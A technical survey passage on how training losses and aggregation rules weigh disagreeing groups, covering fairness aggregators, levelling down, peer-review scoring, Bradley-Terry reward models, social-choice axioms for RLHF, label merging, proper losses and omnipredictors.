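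A concern for equality is another reason to reject separability, but it doesn't support CVaR in this example. Someone who values equality might choose the second model when z = 4 and the first when z = 9, whereas the second has the better CVaR in both cases.

A developer can also give priority to badly served groups without valuing equality, by treating a unit of loss as more important the larger a group's loss already is. How much a group's loss matters then depends only on that group's loss, so this view fits separable aggregators such as the power means. It is the more convincing option when losses have a natural zero, as a count of errors does. If the zero is arbitrary, which model ranks best can depend on where the developer puts it. CVaR avoids this problem.

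The choice of aggregator can affect audits as well as training. In *Beyond base metric*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) examine how auditors combine measurements of many intersectional groups into one fairness score. They find that combining the same measurements in different ways can lead to conflicting verdicts, and argue that auditors should justify the method they use.

### The levelling-down objection

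A developer can narrow the gap in error between groups by raising the best-served group's error and changing nothing else. Pereira and colleagues point out that a developer who minimises only this gap would therefore count a change that helps nobody as an improvement.

Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that research on fair machine learning has by default adopted strict egalitarianism, the view that justice depends only on equality. A strict egalitarian would prefer a world where everyone is equally badly off to one where everyone is better off but unequally so. The paper argues that enforcing equality between groups in machine learning therefore creates avoidable harm for everyone.

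The levelling-down objection is decisive against using the gap as the only measure, because a screening tool judged that way could miss more cancers in group A with no benefit to group C. The objection is weaker against egalitarians who also care about welfare. They can say that levelling down is better in one respect, because it increases equality, but still worse overall. Critics reply that a change can't be better in any respect if it is better for nobody. The philosopher Campbell Brown has challenged these critics to explain what they mean by "better in a respect", since otherwise it is unclear what the egalitarian has got wrong.

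An egalitarian might also say that inequality itself can harm the worse-off group. If patients in group C stop coming to screening because they know that the tool works better for others, making the service more equal could benefit them. But then the loss vector left out part of C's loss. Once the developer includes it, C gains from the change, so the change is no longer levelling down.

Monotonic aggregators such as CVaR never rank a levelled-down model above the original, but some can rank the two equally. The minimax rule gives (1, 2, 6) and (6, 6, 6) the same score, so a developer who follows it could release the second model even though the first is far better for A and B and no worse for C. Averaging the losses of the two worst-off groups also gives (1, 2, 9) and (2, 2, 9) the same score. Power means with finite p don't have this problem, because an increase in any group's loss raises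 the score.

Pereira and colleagues cite the "no unnecessary harm" theorem, by which a minimax model gives every group a loss no higher than it would have under any equal-loss model. If a group had a lower loss under an equal-loss model, every group would have that same loss, so the largest loss would be smaller than under the minimax model, which is impossible. But the theorem applies only to comparisons with equal-loss models. A developer could still choose losses of (6, 6, 6) over (1, 2, 6) if both have the smallest possible largest loss. Pereira and colleagues solve this by including the average loss in the objective, since (1, 2, 6) has the lower average.

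Choosing M2 over M1 is not levelling down, because it lowers C's loss from 9 to 6, although it raises A's from 1 to 6 and B's from 2 to 6. Someone might still think that C's gain doesn't justify the increases for A and B. They would be objecting to how much priority the minimax rule gives the worst-off group, and a smaller p or α would reduce that priority.

### Groups with their own loss functions

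Nearly all of these methods assume that every group has the same loss function. Williamson and Menon calculate each group's risk from one loss, which should ideally capture everything that matters about the problem apart from fairness. A larger group risk then means that the model serves that group worse by a shared standard. If each group has its own loss function, the developer first has to decide when one group's loss counts as larger than another's.

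If the developer divides all of C's losses by 4, C's preferences stay the same, but the loss vectors become (1, 2, 2.25) for M1, (6, 6, 1.5) for M2 and (3, 3, 1.75) for M3. M1's largest, middle and smallest losses are now each lower than the corresponding losses of M2 and M3. Every aggregator that treats the groups equally and satisfies the Pareto condition must therefore choose M1, whatever its p or α. The units affect which groups count as badly served, so they can determine the choice of model regardless of how much priority the aggregator gives those groups.

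The same problem arises when a model makes the same errors in every group. If the screening tool raises 10 false alarms and misses 2 cases per 100 members in each of groups A, B and C, the groups' cost ratios determine their losses only once the developer picks a common anchor.

| Anchor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed case costs 1 in every group | 3.1 | 12 | **42** |
| A false alarm costs 1 in every group | **28** | 12 | 10.5 |

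With the first anchor, group C is the worst off, so minimax training would focus on reducing false alarms in C. With the second, group A is the worst off, and training would focus on reducing missed cases in A.

The difficulty in using these aggregators is justifying a way to compare the groups' losses, not the computation. Cousins notes that his framework allows errors to have different weights for different people, and in his Adult experiment he divides each group's loss by the share of its members who earn at least $50,000. CVaR training also remains convex if every group's loss is convex. The comparison that the developer must justify depends on the aggregator. The minimax rule requires only comparable levels of loss, CVaR also requires comparable differences, and power means require a common unit and a common zero. If some groups are harder to predict than others, the developer must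 also decide whether to use excess loss, so that a group doesn't get priority for errors that no available model could avoid.

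## How training losses settle disagreement in pooled data

The aggregators described so far start from group risks, so the developer has to know who belongs to which group and how bad each error is for them. Often the developer knows neither and has only pooled ratings, labels or comparisons from people who disagree. Training one model on the pooled data still combines their preferences, in a way that depends on the training loss.

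### Mean, median and mode

Suppose five people rate a chatbot's answer 1, 1, 3, 5 and 10, and a model has to predict a single rating without information about who is rating. Its best prediction is the number with the lowest total loss over the five ratings.

| Loss for each rating | Predict 1 | Predict 3 | Predict 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one: 1 unless the prediction is exactly right | **3** | 4 | 5 |
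| Absolute: distance between prediction and rating | 15 | **13** | 14 |
| Squared: square of that distance | 101 | 61 | **56** |

Zero-one loss counts the people whose rating differs from the prediction, so the best prediction is the mode, the most common rating, as in a plurality vote. With absolute loss, raising the prediction slightly brings it closer to every higher rating and further from all the others by the same amount, so the best prediction is the median, with as many ratings above it as below. With squared loss, ratings further from the prediction have more influence on it, and the influences from above and below balance at the mean. If the highest rating were 100 instead of 10, the mean would rise from 4 to 22, while the median and the mode would stay the same.

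The same thing happens with yes-or-no labels. Suppose that groups A, B and C supply equal numbers of labels for the screening tool, using thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. For a patient with a 60% chance of being ill, A and B answer "flag" and C answers "don't flag". Training with zero-one loss produces a tool that flags this patient. Training with squared loss produces a score of 2/3, the share of labels that favour flagging, which a doctor could easily mistake for the patient's probability of illness. If C supplied 60% of the labels, the score would be 0.4 and the zero-one tool would not flag the patient, so the result also depends on each group's share of the labels.

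### Which loss should combine peer reviewers' scores

Reviewers for a scientific conference often score each paper on criteria such as novelty and technical quality, and then give an overall recommendation. They weigh the criteria differently, so a paper's chances depend on who reviews it. The organisers of the AAAI conference in 2013 tried to solve this with a written rule, but many reviewers ignored it. Under the rule, reviewers were supposed to strongly accept any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one criterion and did not score 1 on any, even one that was clearly written but boring.

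Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, proposed learning the rule from the reviews. They fit a function f that turns criteria scores into a recommendation, and require that higher scores never lead to a lower recommendation. If reviewer i gives paper a criteria scores x_ia and a recommendation y_ia, the loss for that reviewer is

E_i = (Σ_a |y_ia − f(x_ia)|^p)^(1/p),

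and the total loss is (Σ_i E_i^q)^(1/q). With p = q, this pools all the reviews regardless of who wrote them. As q grows, the reviewers whose views f fits worst count for more, much as the worst-off groups do in a power mean.

No independent record shows which papers deserved acceptance, so Noothigattu and colleagues chose p and q by three axioms:

- Consensus: if every reviewer gives a paper the same recommendation, so does f.
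- Efficiency: if paper a's recommendations, sorted from lowest to highest, are each at least as high as paper b's, then f ranks a at least as high as b.
- Strategyproofness: no reviewer can bring the results closer to their own opinions by misreporting their recommendations.

Only p = q = 1 satisfies all three. The proof covers the case where every reviewer reviews every paper and they all agree on the criteria scores. In that case, the method gives each paper its median recommendation, or the lower of the two middle ones if the number of reviewers is even.

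The five ratings above show why the median resists manipulation. The person who rated the answer 5 could raise the mean from 4 to 5 by claiming to rate it 10. The same lie wouldn't move the median, because that person's rating was already above it.

Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to 9,197 reviews from the 2017 IJCAI conference. The papers it selected overlapped by 79.2% with those the conference accepted. The method would therefore have changed about a fifth of the decisions to accept, but the comparison can't show whether the changes would have been improvements.

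Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, object that the median ignores too much. A submission with recommendations of 8, 8, 3 and 8 gets the same result as one with 8, 8, 9 and 8, although reviewers clearly liked the second more. Their consistency axiom requires a strictly higher result for the second submission. Any loss with p = q > 1 satisfies it, including squared loss, which gives the two submissions 6.75 and 8.25. But they also prove that a continuous method can't satisfy consensus, consistency and strategyproofness together, so if the result responds to every reviewer's score, some reviewer can gain by exaggerating.

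Barceló and colleagues' more damaging criticism is that the method assumes reviewers agree on the criteria scores. Without this assumption, it satisfies none of the three original axioms for any finite p and q. They recover consensus and efficiency by rewriting those two axioms to take the criteria scores into account, but strategyproofness still fails, and a tiny change in one score can have a large effect.

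A version of their example with invented numbers shows how. Reviewers 2 and 3 give paper A 6 for quality and recommend 4, while reviewer 1 gives paper B 5.9 for quality and recommends 8. The function can't give a lower recommendation for higher quality, so it can't assign 8 to a quality of 5.9 and 4 to a quality of 6. With absolute loss, two reviews outweigh one, so reviewer 1's recommendation for B becomes 4. If reviewer 1 had given B 6.1 for quality, there would be no conflict and the 8 would stand. That small change would raise B's median recommendation from 4 to 8 if the other two reviewers' adjusted recommendations for B were 4 and 8.

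Restricting f to a linear function of the criteria scores removes these jumps, but then consensus fails. Earlier experiments also suggest that reviewers don't combine criteria linearly. The organisers of AAAI 2022 reportedly used the original method to find reviews that weighted the criteria unusually. That seems reasonable if a person then reads the flagged reviews, but the jumps are a strong reason not to let the method decide which papers to accept.

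The choice between median and mean depends partly on the raters' motives. Reviewers may compete with the people they review, so the median's resistance to manipulation is valuable. Paid raters with no stake in the result have less reason to exaggerate, so using the median discards information about a dissatisfied minority with little benefit.

### Pairwise comparisons and the Borda count

People also use rating scales differently. Barceló and colleagues mention a report that some reviewers of radiology papers consistently gave lower scores than average, while others consistently gave higher ones. Asking people which of two options they prefer avoids this problem, and chatbot developers often do this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses such comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical reward, and then trains the chatbot to produce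 answers with high rewards.

The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a person picks option a over option b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))),

where r(a) and r(b) are the rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a larger gap brings it closer to 0 or 1. When somebody picks a, the training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, log(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))). If there are only two options and a share s of people pick a, the loss is lowest when r(a) − r(b) = log(s/(1 − s)). With s = 0.6, the gap is about 0.41.

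Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with more options, the learned rewards rank the options by Borda count, which here is an option's average share of wins against the others. The result holds even if the comparisons come from groups with different preferences and the reward model has no information about which group a person belongs to. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a model that can give any option any reward.

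At the lowest loss, the number of wins the model predicts for each option must equal its actual number of wins, because otherwise a small change in that option's reward would reduce the loss. An option with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. This argument leaves out a small penalty on large rewards that the theorem includes.

Reward models are therefore sensitive to the list of options, as the Borda count is. In the earlier example, adding two poor screening models changed the Borda winner from M1 to M3. If three groups of equal size compared the same models in pairs, adding those two would also move the highest reward from M1 to M3, although A and B would still prefer M1 to every rival.

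A majority prefers M1 to each of the other options, which makes it a Condorcet winner, but Bradley-Terry training fails to rank it first. Bradley-Terry training also fails pairwise majority consistency, which requires the learned ranking to match the majority's preference on every pair, provided that those preferences contain no cycle and the model can represent the ranking. It does satisfy the Pareto condition in this setting. If everybody prefers a to b, it ranks a above b, because a wins every comparison with b and wins at least as often as b against any third option.

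Breaking the majority conditions isn't obviously a fault, since in this example they require M1, which gives group C a loss of 9, while M3 gives it 7. But the developer gets M3 only because of two models that nobody would release, not because anyone judged that C's losses deserve more weight.

### When comparisons and mean value disagree

Comparisons record which option people prefer but not by how much. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer option a and 40% strongly prefer option b.

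| | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 1 | 0 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 10 |
| Mean value | 0.6 | **4.0** |
| Share who prefer it | **60%** | 40% |

A reward model fitted to comparisons gives a the higher reward, by the 0.41 calculated above. Someone who minimises expected loss over the whole population would choose b. If the minority valued b at 1.4 instead of 10, its mean value would be 0.56 and a would have both the higher reward and the higher mean value, yet the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of learning from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, always recovers the order of the mean values. Changing the loss can't solve this, because the necessary information is missing from the data.

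The paper illustrates this with a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention them less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money.

Asking people for ratings and fitting them with squared loss would recover the mean values, but only if a unit on the rating scale means the same thing to everybody. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

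Except for some unusual distributions, the learned rewards follow the mean values if people's departures from the mean are independent between options and have the same distribution for each option. The example doesn't meet this condition because opinions about b vary far more than opinions about a.

The example also assumes that people always pick the option they value more. Suppose instead that they choose with the randomness the Bradley-Terry model describes, using their own values as rewards. Members of the majority then pick a only 73% of the time, because they are close to indifferent, while members of the minority almost always pick b. Overall, a wins only 44% of the comparisons, so b gets the higher reward. Strength of preference can therefore affect the result, because people with stronger preferences choose more consistently. But consistency is a poor measure of strength of preference,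 since careful raters are also more consistent than careless ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling on a real dataset. In half of the comparisons, people chose the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half they chose the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then checked whether each model scored harmful answers above harmless ones for jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

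| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model's compromise between helpfulness and safety came from the data mix and the loss rather than an explicit choice. The researchers also trained a model that estimates a range of values for each answer. Scoring answers by the bottom of that range reduced the harmful preferences to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%.

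### Reward models that have to generalise

A chatbot can produce far more answers than people can compare, so a reward model has to predict rewards from features of the answer. The simplest such model is linear, meaning the reward is a weighted sum of the features. It can't represent every ranking. If three answers are described by a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings, that order and its reverse.

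Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that Bradley-Terry training fails the Pareto condition when the reward must be linear in a set of features. The fitted reward can rank one answer above another when everybody prefers the second. This can happen even if each person's preferences are linear in the same features, so that a linear reward respecting the unanimous preference exists. The theorem covers a broad class of convex losses, all of which also fail pairwise majority consistency.

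Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example involving only one person. With numbers filled in, three answers a, b and c have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), and the person gives the features weights of 0.1 and 1. The answers are then worth 0.1, 0 and 0.009 to the person, who therefore prefers c to b. A linear reward is fitted to the person's comparisons, and its weight vector must have length 1. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from the others almost entirely in the first feature. Nearly all the weight therefore goes to that feature, which gives b a reward of about 0 and c about −0.01. Reversing b and c adds very little to the loss because their features are so similar.

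Ordinary training sets no fixed limit on the length of the weights, but disagreement can keep them small. Larger weights widen the gap between the scores of two disputed answers, which raises the loss for everyone who prefers the lower-scoring one. When the weights stay small, comparisons that are common or involve very different answers determine most of their direction.

Using a more flexible model doesn't guarantee the Pareto condition. Hollender and Kraiczy show that for polynomials of any fixed degree, there is a dataset on which training violates it. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. The datasets in these proofs grow with the model. For example, the construction for a polynomial of degree 10 needs 112 specially placed answers. The theorems don't establish how often a large reward model would violate the condition on ordinary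 data.

Changing the data can help linear rewards satisfy the Pareto condition. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that they satisfy it, under some further assumptions, if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Real data doesn't meet these requirements, but a developer could bring it closer by choosing or reweighting comparisons.

Ge and colleagues examine two other approaches. The first trains only on the majority's verdict for each pair of answers, which restores pairwise majority consistency. But they prove that no rule using only these verdicts can guarantee the Pareto condition when the reward must be linear. The second replaces loss minimisation with a rule based on Copeland scores. An answer's Copeland score is the number of other answers it beats by majority vote. The rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality,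 fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that some linear reward could rank there without violating a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score.

| Method | Pareto condition | Pairwise majority consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, any rewards possible | Yes | No |
| Bradley-Terry, linear rewards | No | No |
| Bradley-Terry, linear rewards, evenly spread comparisons | Yes | No |
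| Loss on majority verdicts, linear rewards | No | Yes |
| Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, linear rewards | Yes | Yes |

Thousands of raters rarely all agree, so Pareto violations may matter little in ordinary RLHF. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the Pareto condition is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An answer that is better on all three should get a higher reward, but training can fail to give it one.

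### Losses designed to satisfy chosen axioms

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design losses to imitate particular voting rules. One target is the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons and always puts a Condorcet winner first. If Δ is the reward of the answer a person picked minus the reward of the one they rejected, their Soft Kemeny loss is

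1 / (1 + e^(Δ/τ)).

This is close to 0 when the model ranks the pair correctly by a clear margin and close to 1 when it gets the order wrong by a clear margin. As τ shrinks, the total approaches the number of comparisons the model gets wrong. But the loss is almost flat where the model is wrong by a clear margin, so training may fail to correct such mistakes.

Their other loss, Soft Copeland, is meant to reproduce the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in majority comparisons. It also levels off for clear wins and losses, and it adds a small penalty on large margins. Their proofs show that the loss favours the majority's choice for a single pair, and that a smoothed score counts wins correctly within a ranking the model has already learned. They don't show that minimising the loss over many pairs gives Copeland's ranking. If the curve sharpens into a step and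 the penalty disappears, this loss also just counts wrong comparisons, so minimising it gives Kemeny's ranking instead.

An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial preferences over 5, 7 and 9 options, with a separate reward for each option. The preferences included clear rankings, near ties and majority cycles. Bradley-Terry training failed to find the Copeland winner when there were cycles or near ties. Soft Copeland usually found it when the majorities were stable, and Soft Kemeny came much closer to Kemeny's ranking than Bradley-Terry did. In a separate test with comparisons from a mixture of hidden groups, Soft Kemeny always ranked a Condorcet winner first when one existed. The results appear only as plots, and the experiments used no human data.

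They also list Bradley-Terry, linear Kemeny and majority-based rules as satisfying the Pareto condition. All three do if the model can represent every ranking, but Ge and colleagues proved that all three can violate the condition when rewards are linear.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add the axioms to the training problem as constraints. They give each answer c in the data a linear reward plus its own correction ε_c. For every pair on which people are unanimous or a majority agrees, the preferred answer's reward must be higher by at least a small margin. If the majorities form cycles, the method drops some majority pairs to break them, but never a unanimous one. It then finds the smallest total correction that meets these requirements by solving a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

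New answers have no corrections, so a developer can use only the linear part, which can still get pairs wrong. A second version of the program therefore adds a penalty for every pair on which the linear part falls short of the margin.

They tested both versions on data from an experiment in AI-assisted deliberation, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a question. Each trial used 500 questions and 2,000 statements, with 768 features per statement. The table shows the share of pairs that the linear part ranked in the wrong order.

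| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest correction | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% | 309 s |
| With penalty for wrong pairs | **0.44%** | **1.72%** | **1.39%** | 722 s |
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% | 2,979 s |

The difference is large, but the comparison favours the new methods because they train on the same unanimous and majority pairs that the test counts, while Bradley-Terry training is designed to predict individual choices. Nasipuri and colleagues describe no test on held-out questions, and with 768 features a linear model can fit many pairs without learning much that applies to new ones. The experiment shows that linear rewards could agree with nearly all the majorities in these data, and that Bradley-Terry training didn't find such rewards. It leaves open whether the new rewards would also be better for new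 statements.

### Adding losses or merging labels

Sometimes the developer knows where each label came from. A search engine might have one label for whether a human rater found a document relevant and another for whether users clicked on it. The developer can compute a separate loss for each label and train on the sum, or merge the labels first and train on the result. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (Lukasik, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches for models that rank cases, when each label is either positive or negative.

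They measure performance by the area under the curve (AUC). For one label, this is the share of pairs, each with one positive and one negative case, in which the model scores the positive case higher. Let η_k(x) be the probability that case x is positive for label k, and π_k the share of all cases that are. If the developer maximises the sum of the AUCs, the best model ranks cases by

Σ_k η_k(x) / (π_k(1 − π_k)).

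Dividing by the share of positive cases times the share of negative cases implicitly weights each label. AUC is an average over pairs of a positive and a negative case, and a very rare or very common label has fewer such pairs, so each pair counts for more. If one label is positive for half of the cases and another for 10%, the weights are 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4 and 1/(0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 11.1. The rarer label gets almost three times the weight, although the developer gave both AUCs equal importance.

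The effect is greatest when there are two labels and each case's labels are certain. A case that is positive only for the rarer label then always ranks above one that is positive only for the more common label. Lukasik and colleagues call this "label dictatorship". The more common label still breaks ties, so a case that is positive for both labels ranks above one that is positive only for the rarer label.

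The alternative is to add the labels, so that a case positive for both gets 2, and to penalise each wrongly ordered pair in proportion to the difference between the two cases' totals. The best model then ranks cases by Σ_k η_k(x), with no hidden weights. If every wrongly ordered pair gets the same penalty instead, the best model can violate the Pareto condition, meaning that another model has a higher AUC for one label and no lower AUC for the other.

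A developer who adds the AUCs can get the same ranking as merging the labels by multiplying each AUC by π_k(1 − π_k), which cancels the hidden weights. The choice is whether to count every label equally or every pair of cases equally. With two certain labels, any unequal weights make one label dominate, even if the developer chose the weights deliberately.

In experiments, merging the labels treated them somewhat more evenly than adding the losses did. Lukasik and colleagues ranked bank customers by whether they had a mortgage and whether they had another loan, after resampling the data so that 90% had a mortgage. Over 25 trials, merging gave average AUCs of 0.616 for mortgages and 0.562 for loans, while adding gave 0.626 and 0.555. Adding the losses favored the skewed mortgage label, as the theory predicts, but the differences are only about 0.01. On a search dataset labeled for clicks and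 relevance, both methods had an AUC of 0.73 for clicks, while merging had 0.68 for relevance and adding had 0.67. The gap was larger in artificial data with nearly certain labels, so developers have the most reason to check for hidden weights when the labels are clear-cut and one is much rarer than the other.

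## Learning without fixing one loss in advance

Adding the groups' losses or merging their labels settles their disagreement during training, where it is easy to miss how much weight each group gets. Sometimes the developer can keep the disagreement out of training by training a model only to predict what will happen and letting each group decide how to act on the predictions.

### Proper losses and separate thresholds

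This approach needs a training loss that rewards honest probabilities. A loss is proper if somebody who believes that an event has probability q minimises their expected loss by reporting q, and strictly proper if every other report is worse. Squared loss is strictly proper. Reporting p has an expected loss of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which changes at a rate of 2(p − q) as p rises, so it is lowest at p = q. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is strictly proper too. Absolute loss is not. Its expected value is q + (1 − 2q)p, which is lowest at p = 0 whenever q is below one half. A screening tool trained with absolute loss would report 0 for a patient with a 30% chance of being ill, and group A couldn't tell that this patient is above its threshold of 0.1.

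Suppose that each group has 400 patients, and that the tool gives 100 of them each of the probabilities 0.05, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. A false alarm and a missed case cost 1 and 9 for group A, 1 and 1 for B, and 4 and 1 for C. If the probabilities are calibrated within each group, the expected results per group are:

| Threshold | Missed cases | False alarms | A's total loss | B's total loss | C's total loss |
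|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 120 | **165** | 125 | 485 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 50 | 365 | **85** | 235 |
| 0.8 | 95 | 10 | 865 | 105 | **135** |

Any shared threshold leaves at least two groups with a higher loss than necessary. If each group applies its own threshold to its own patients, the losses are 165, 85 and 135, the lowest figure in each column. The developer doesn't have to compare A's losses with C's, and the groups only have to agree on what counts as ill.

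### Weighting the loss before or after training

A developer could instead train a separate version of the tool for group A, with a loss that counts missed cases nine times as heavily. In theory, a cut-off of 0.5 on this version's score flags the same patients as a cut-off of 0.1 on the true probability. If the loss is a weighted log loss, an ideally trained model outputs 9q/(9q + 1 − q) for a patient whose true probability is q, which equals 0.9/1.8 = 0.5 at q = 0.1.

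Real models learn imperfectly, and the loss affects what they learn. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, for a user who gives cases of pneumonia 99 times the weight of other cases. They compared training on the weighted loss with training on the ordinary loss and then adjusting the predictions. Adjusting afterwards gave a lower weighted loss on the test data at every stage of training and in every run. It also did better with a different type of network that classified everyday images.

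Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, offers a general explanation. In this model, training chooses how finely to separate patients by risk. Finer separation reduces the expected loss but has a cost, which represents limited data, limited model capacity or penalties on complexity. Gans proves that for two possible outcomes, applying preferences after training is at least as good for every user who minimises expected loss, under three main conditions:

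- Building the preferences into the loss makes finer separation less valuable in training.
- One of the two resulting models separates patients at least as finely as the other, so that the coarser predictions are a blurred version of the finer ones.
- Users can turn probabilities into their best decisions at no cost.

Blurring does harm that no later adjustment can repair. Suppose a tool gives half of C's patients a probability of 0.3 and the other half 0.9. C flags only those at 0.9, and its expected loss per patient is (0.3 + 4 × 0.1)/2 = 0.35. A blurred version that gives the two halves 0.45 and 0.75 has the same average, but no patient reaches C's threshold of 0.8, so C flags no one and its expected loss rises to 0.6.

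For weighted log loss, Gans shows that the first condition holds only if neither weight is above 1. Weights of 1 for ill patients and 1/9 for healthy ones therefore satisfy it, but weights of 9 and 1 do not, although they express the same preference. The larger weights penalize every error more heavily relative to the cost of learning, so in this model they can lead to finer predictions than the ordinary loss. The theorem therefore doesn't show that weighting harms learning in general. The experiments are better evidence for adjusting afterwards, but they cover only two tasks, and 99 to 1 is an extreme ratio.

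The third condition can also fail. Gans cites a study of radiologists who received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system and often overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements. If using probabilities takes effort, building preferences into training can be better, provided that the effort saved is worth more than the information lost. However, a developer can often save users the same effort without losing information, by keeping the probabilities hidden and showing each group a recommendation based on its own threshold.

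Gans applies similar reasoning to chatbots. Strong RLHF training with fixed weights on criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness makes a chatbot give mostly the answers that score best under those weights. The alternative is to generate several answers and choose one for each user by that user's own weights. Gans proves that an ideal version, which can choose from every possible answer, does better on average if users' weights sometimes favour a different answer. A real system can compare only a few answers, and each one takes computing time, so the practical benefit will be smaller.

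### Omnipredictors

Training with a proper loss produces true probabilities only if the model is flexible enough and has enough data. Calibration alone is a much weaker property. For example, a tool that gives every patient the average rate of illness is calibrated but useless for deciding whom to flag.

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how a limited model can fail. A patient has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the probability of illness is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). With the screening tool's thresholds, A should flag a patient when x₁ ≥ x₂/9, B when x₁ ≥ x₂ and C when x₁ ≥ 4x₂. The boundaries of these rules are straight lines with different slopes. If the developer trains a linear score for B, such as x₁ − x₂, changing the cut-off shifts B's line without changing its slope, so it never becomes the line that A or C needs, and recalibrating the score doesn't help.

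An omnipredictor avoids this problem. It is a predictor p(x) that users can adapt to any loss in a family, with results nearly as good as those of the best model for that loss in a comparison class. Formally, for every loss ℓ in the family there is a function k_ℓ such that

average of ℓ(y, k_ℓ(p(x))) ≤ average of ℓ(y, c(x)) + δ

for every model c in the comparison class, where y is the outcome and δ is a small error. The function k_ℓ treats p(x) as if it were the true probability and picks the decision with the lowest expected loss, so A's version simply flags everybody at 0.1 or above. Applying it requires no data and no retraining.

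The true probabilities meet this definition for every loss, with δ = 0, but learning them from a sample is impossible in general. An omnipredictor only has to match the models in the comparison class. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) shows that this restriction is essential, because if the class contains every possible model, finding an omnipredictor for proper losses is as hard as estimating the true probabilities.

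Gopalan and colleagues construct omnipredictors through multicalibration, which originally meant calibration within each of many subgroups that may overlap. They use a version based on covariance, which sorts patients into sets that receive the same prediction. Within these sets, the output of any comparison model c must have almost no covariance with illness, at most α on average. Once a doctor knows a patient's prediction, the output of c therefore helps little in telling who is ill.

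To see why this is enough, take the patients who all received a prediction of 0.3, and any comparison model c:

1. Replace c's outputs for the patients who are in fact ill with their average, and do the same for the healthy patients. If the loss is convex, this can't raise the average loss.
2. The two averages are almost equal, because c hardly varies with illness in this set. Replacing both with a single number therefore adds little to the loss.
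3. So c does hardly better than one decision applied to all these patients. The best single decision for a set in which 30% are ill is the one k_ℓ picks.

The resulting error δ is at most 2αs, where s is the steepest rate at which the loss changes with the decision (some losses, such as exponential loss, add a small extra term). For the screening tool, s is the loss a group assigns to its more serious error, which is 9 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C. With α = 0.01, each group's average loss exceeds the best comparison model's by at most 2% of that group's s. The 2% bound doesn't depend on the units in which a group states its losses.

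The guarantee covers convex losses that don't change too steeply, including squared loss, log loss and losses that weight false positives and false negatives differently. Gopalan and colleagues show that it can fail for non-convex losses. It can also fail when the comparison models are yes-or-no rules made by applying cut-offs to the scores used in the multicalibration check. A developer who wants to match such rules has to include them in the comparison class from the start.

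An omnipredictor may have to be more complicated than the models it is compared with. In the example with two measurements, no linear model can be an omnipredictor, even if every comparison model is linear. An omnipredictor can also require more data. According to *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026), multicalibration with error ε takes roughly 1/ε³ examples, while more direct routes to omniprediction take only about 1/ε², multiplied by a measure of how complex the losses and models are. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data through multicalibration, but about four times as much by the direct routes. Minimising a single known loss also takes about 1/ε² examples, so serving many losses can require little more data than serving one.

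Before Noarov and Roth's work, methods with these rates generally relied on random predictions, so two identical patients could receive different probabilities. Fixing the random choices once, in advance, doesn't always work. In Noarov and Roth's example, there are two equally common types of patient, one always healthy and one always ill. The tool gives a healthy patient a prediction of 1/3 with probability 2/3, and a prediction of 2/3 otherwise. For an ill patient, it swaps the two predictions. A third of the patients given 1/3 are ill, as are two thirds of those given 2/3, so the tool is calibrated. But if it always gave each type the same one of these two numbers, it would be miscalibrated for everyone. Noarov and Roth therefore first restrict the predictions for each type of case to a range that narrows as data about it accumulate, and then fix the random choices.

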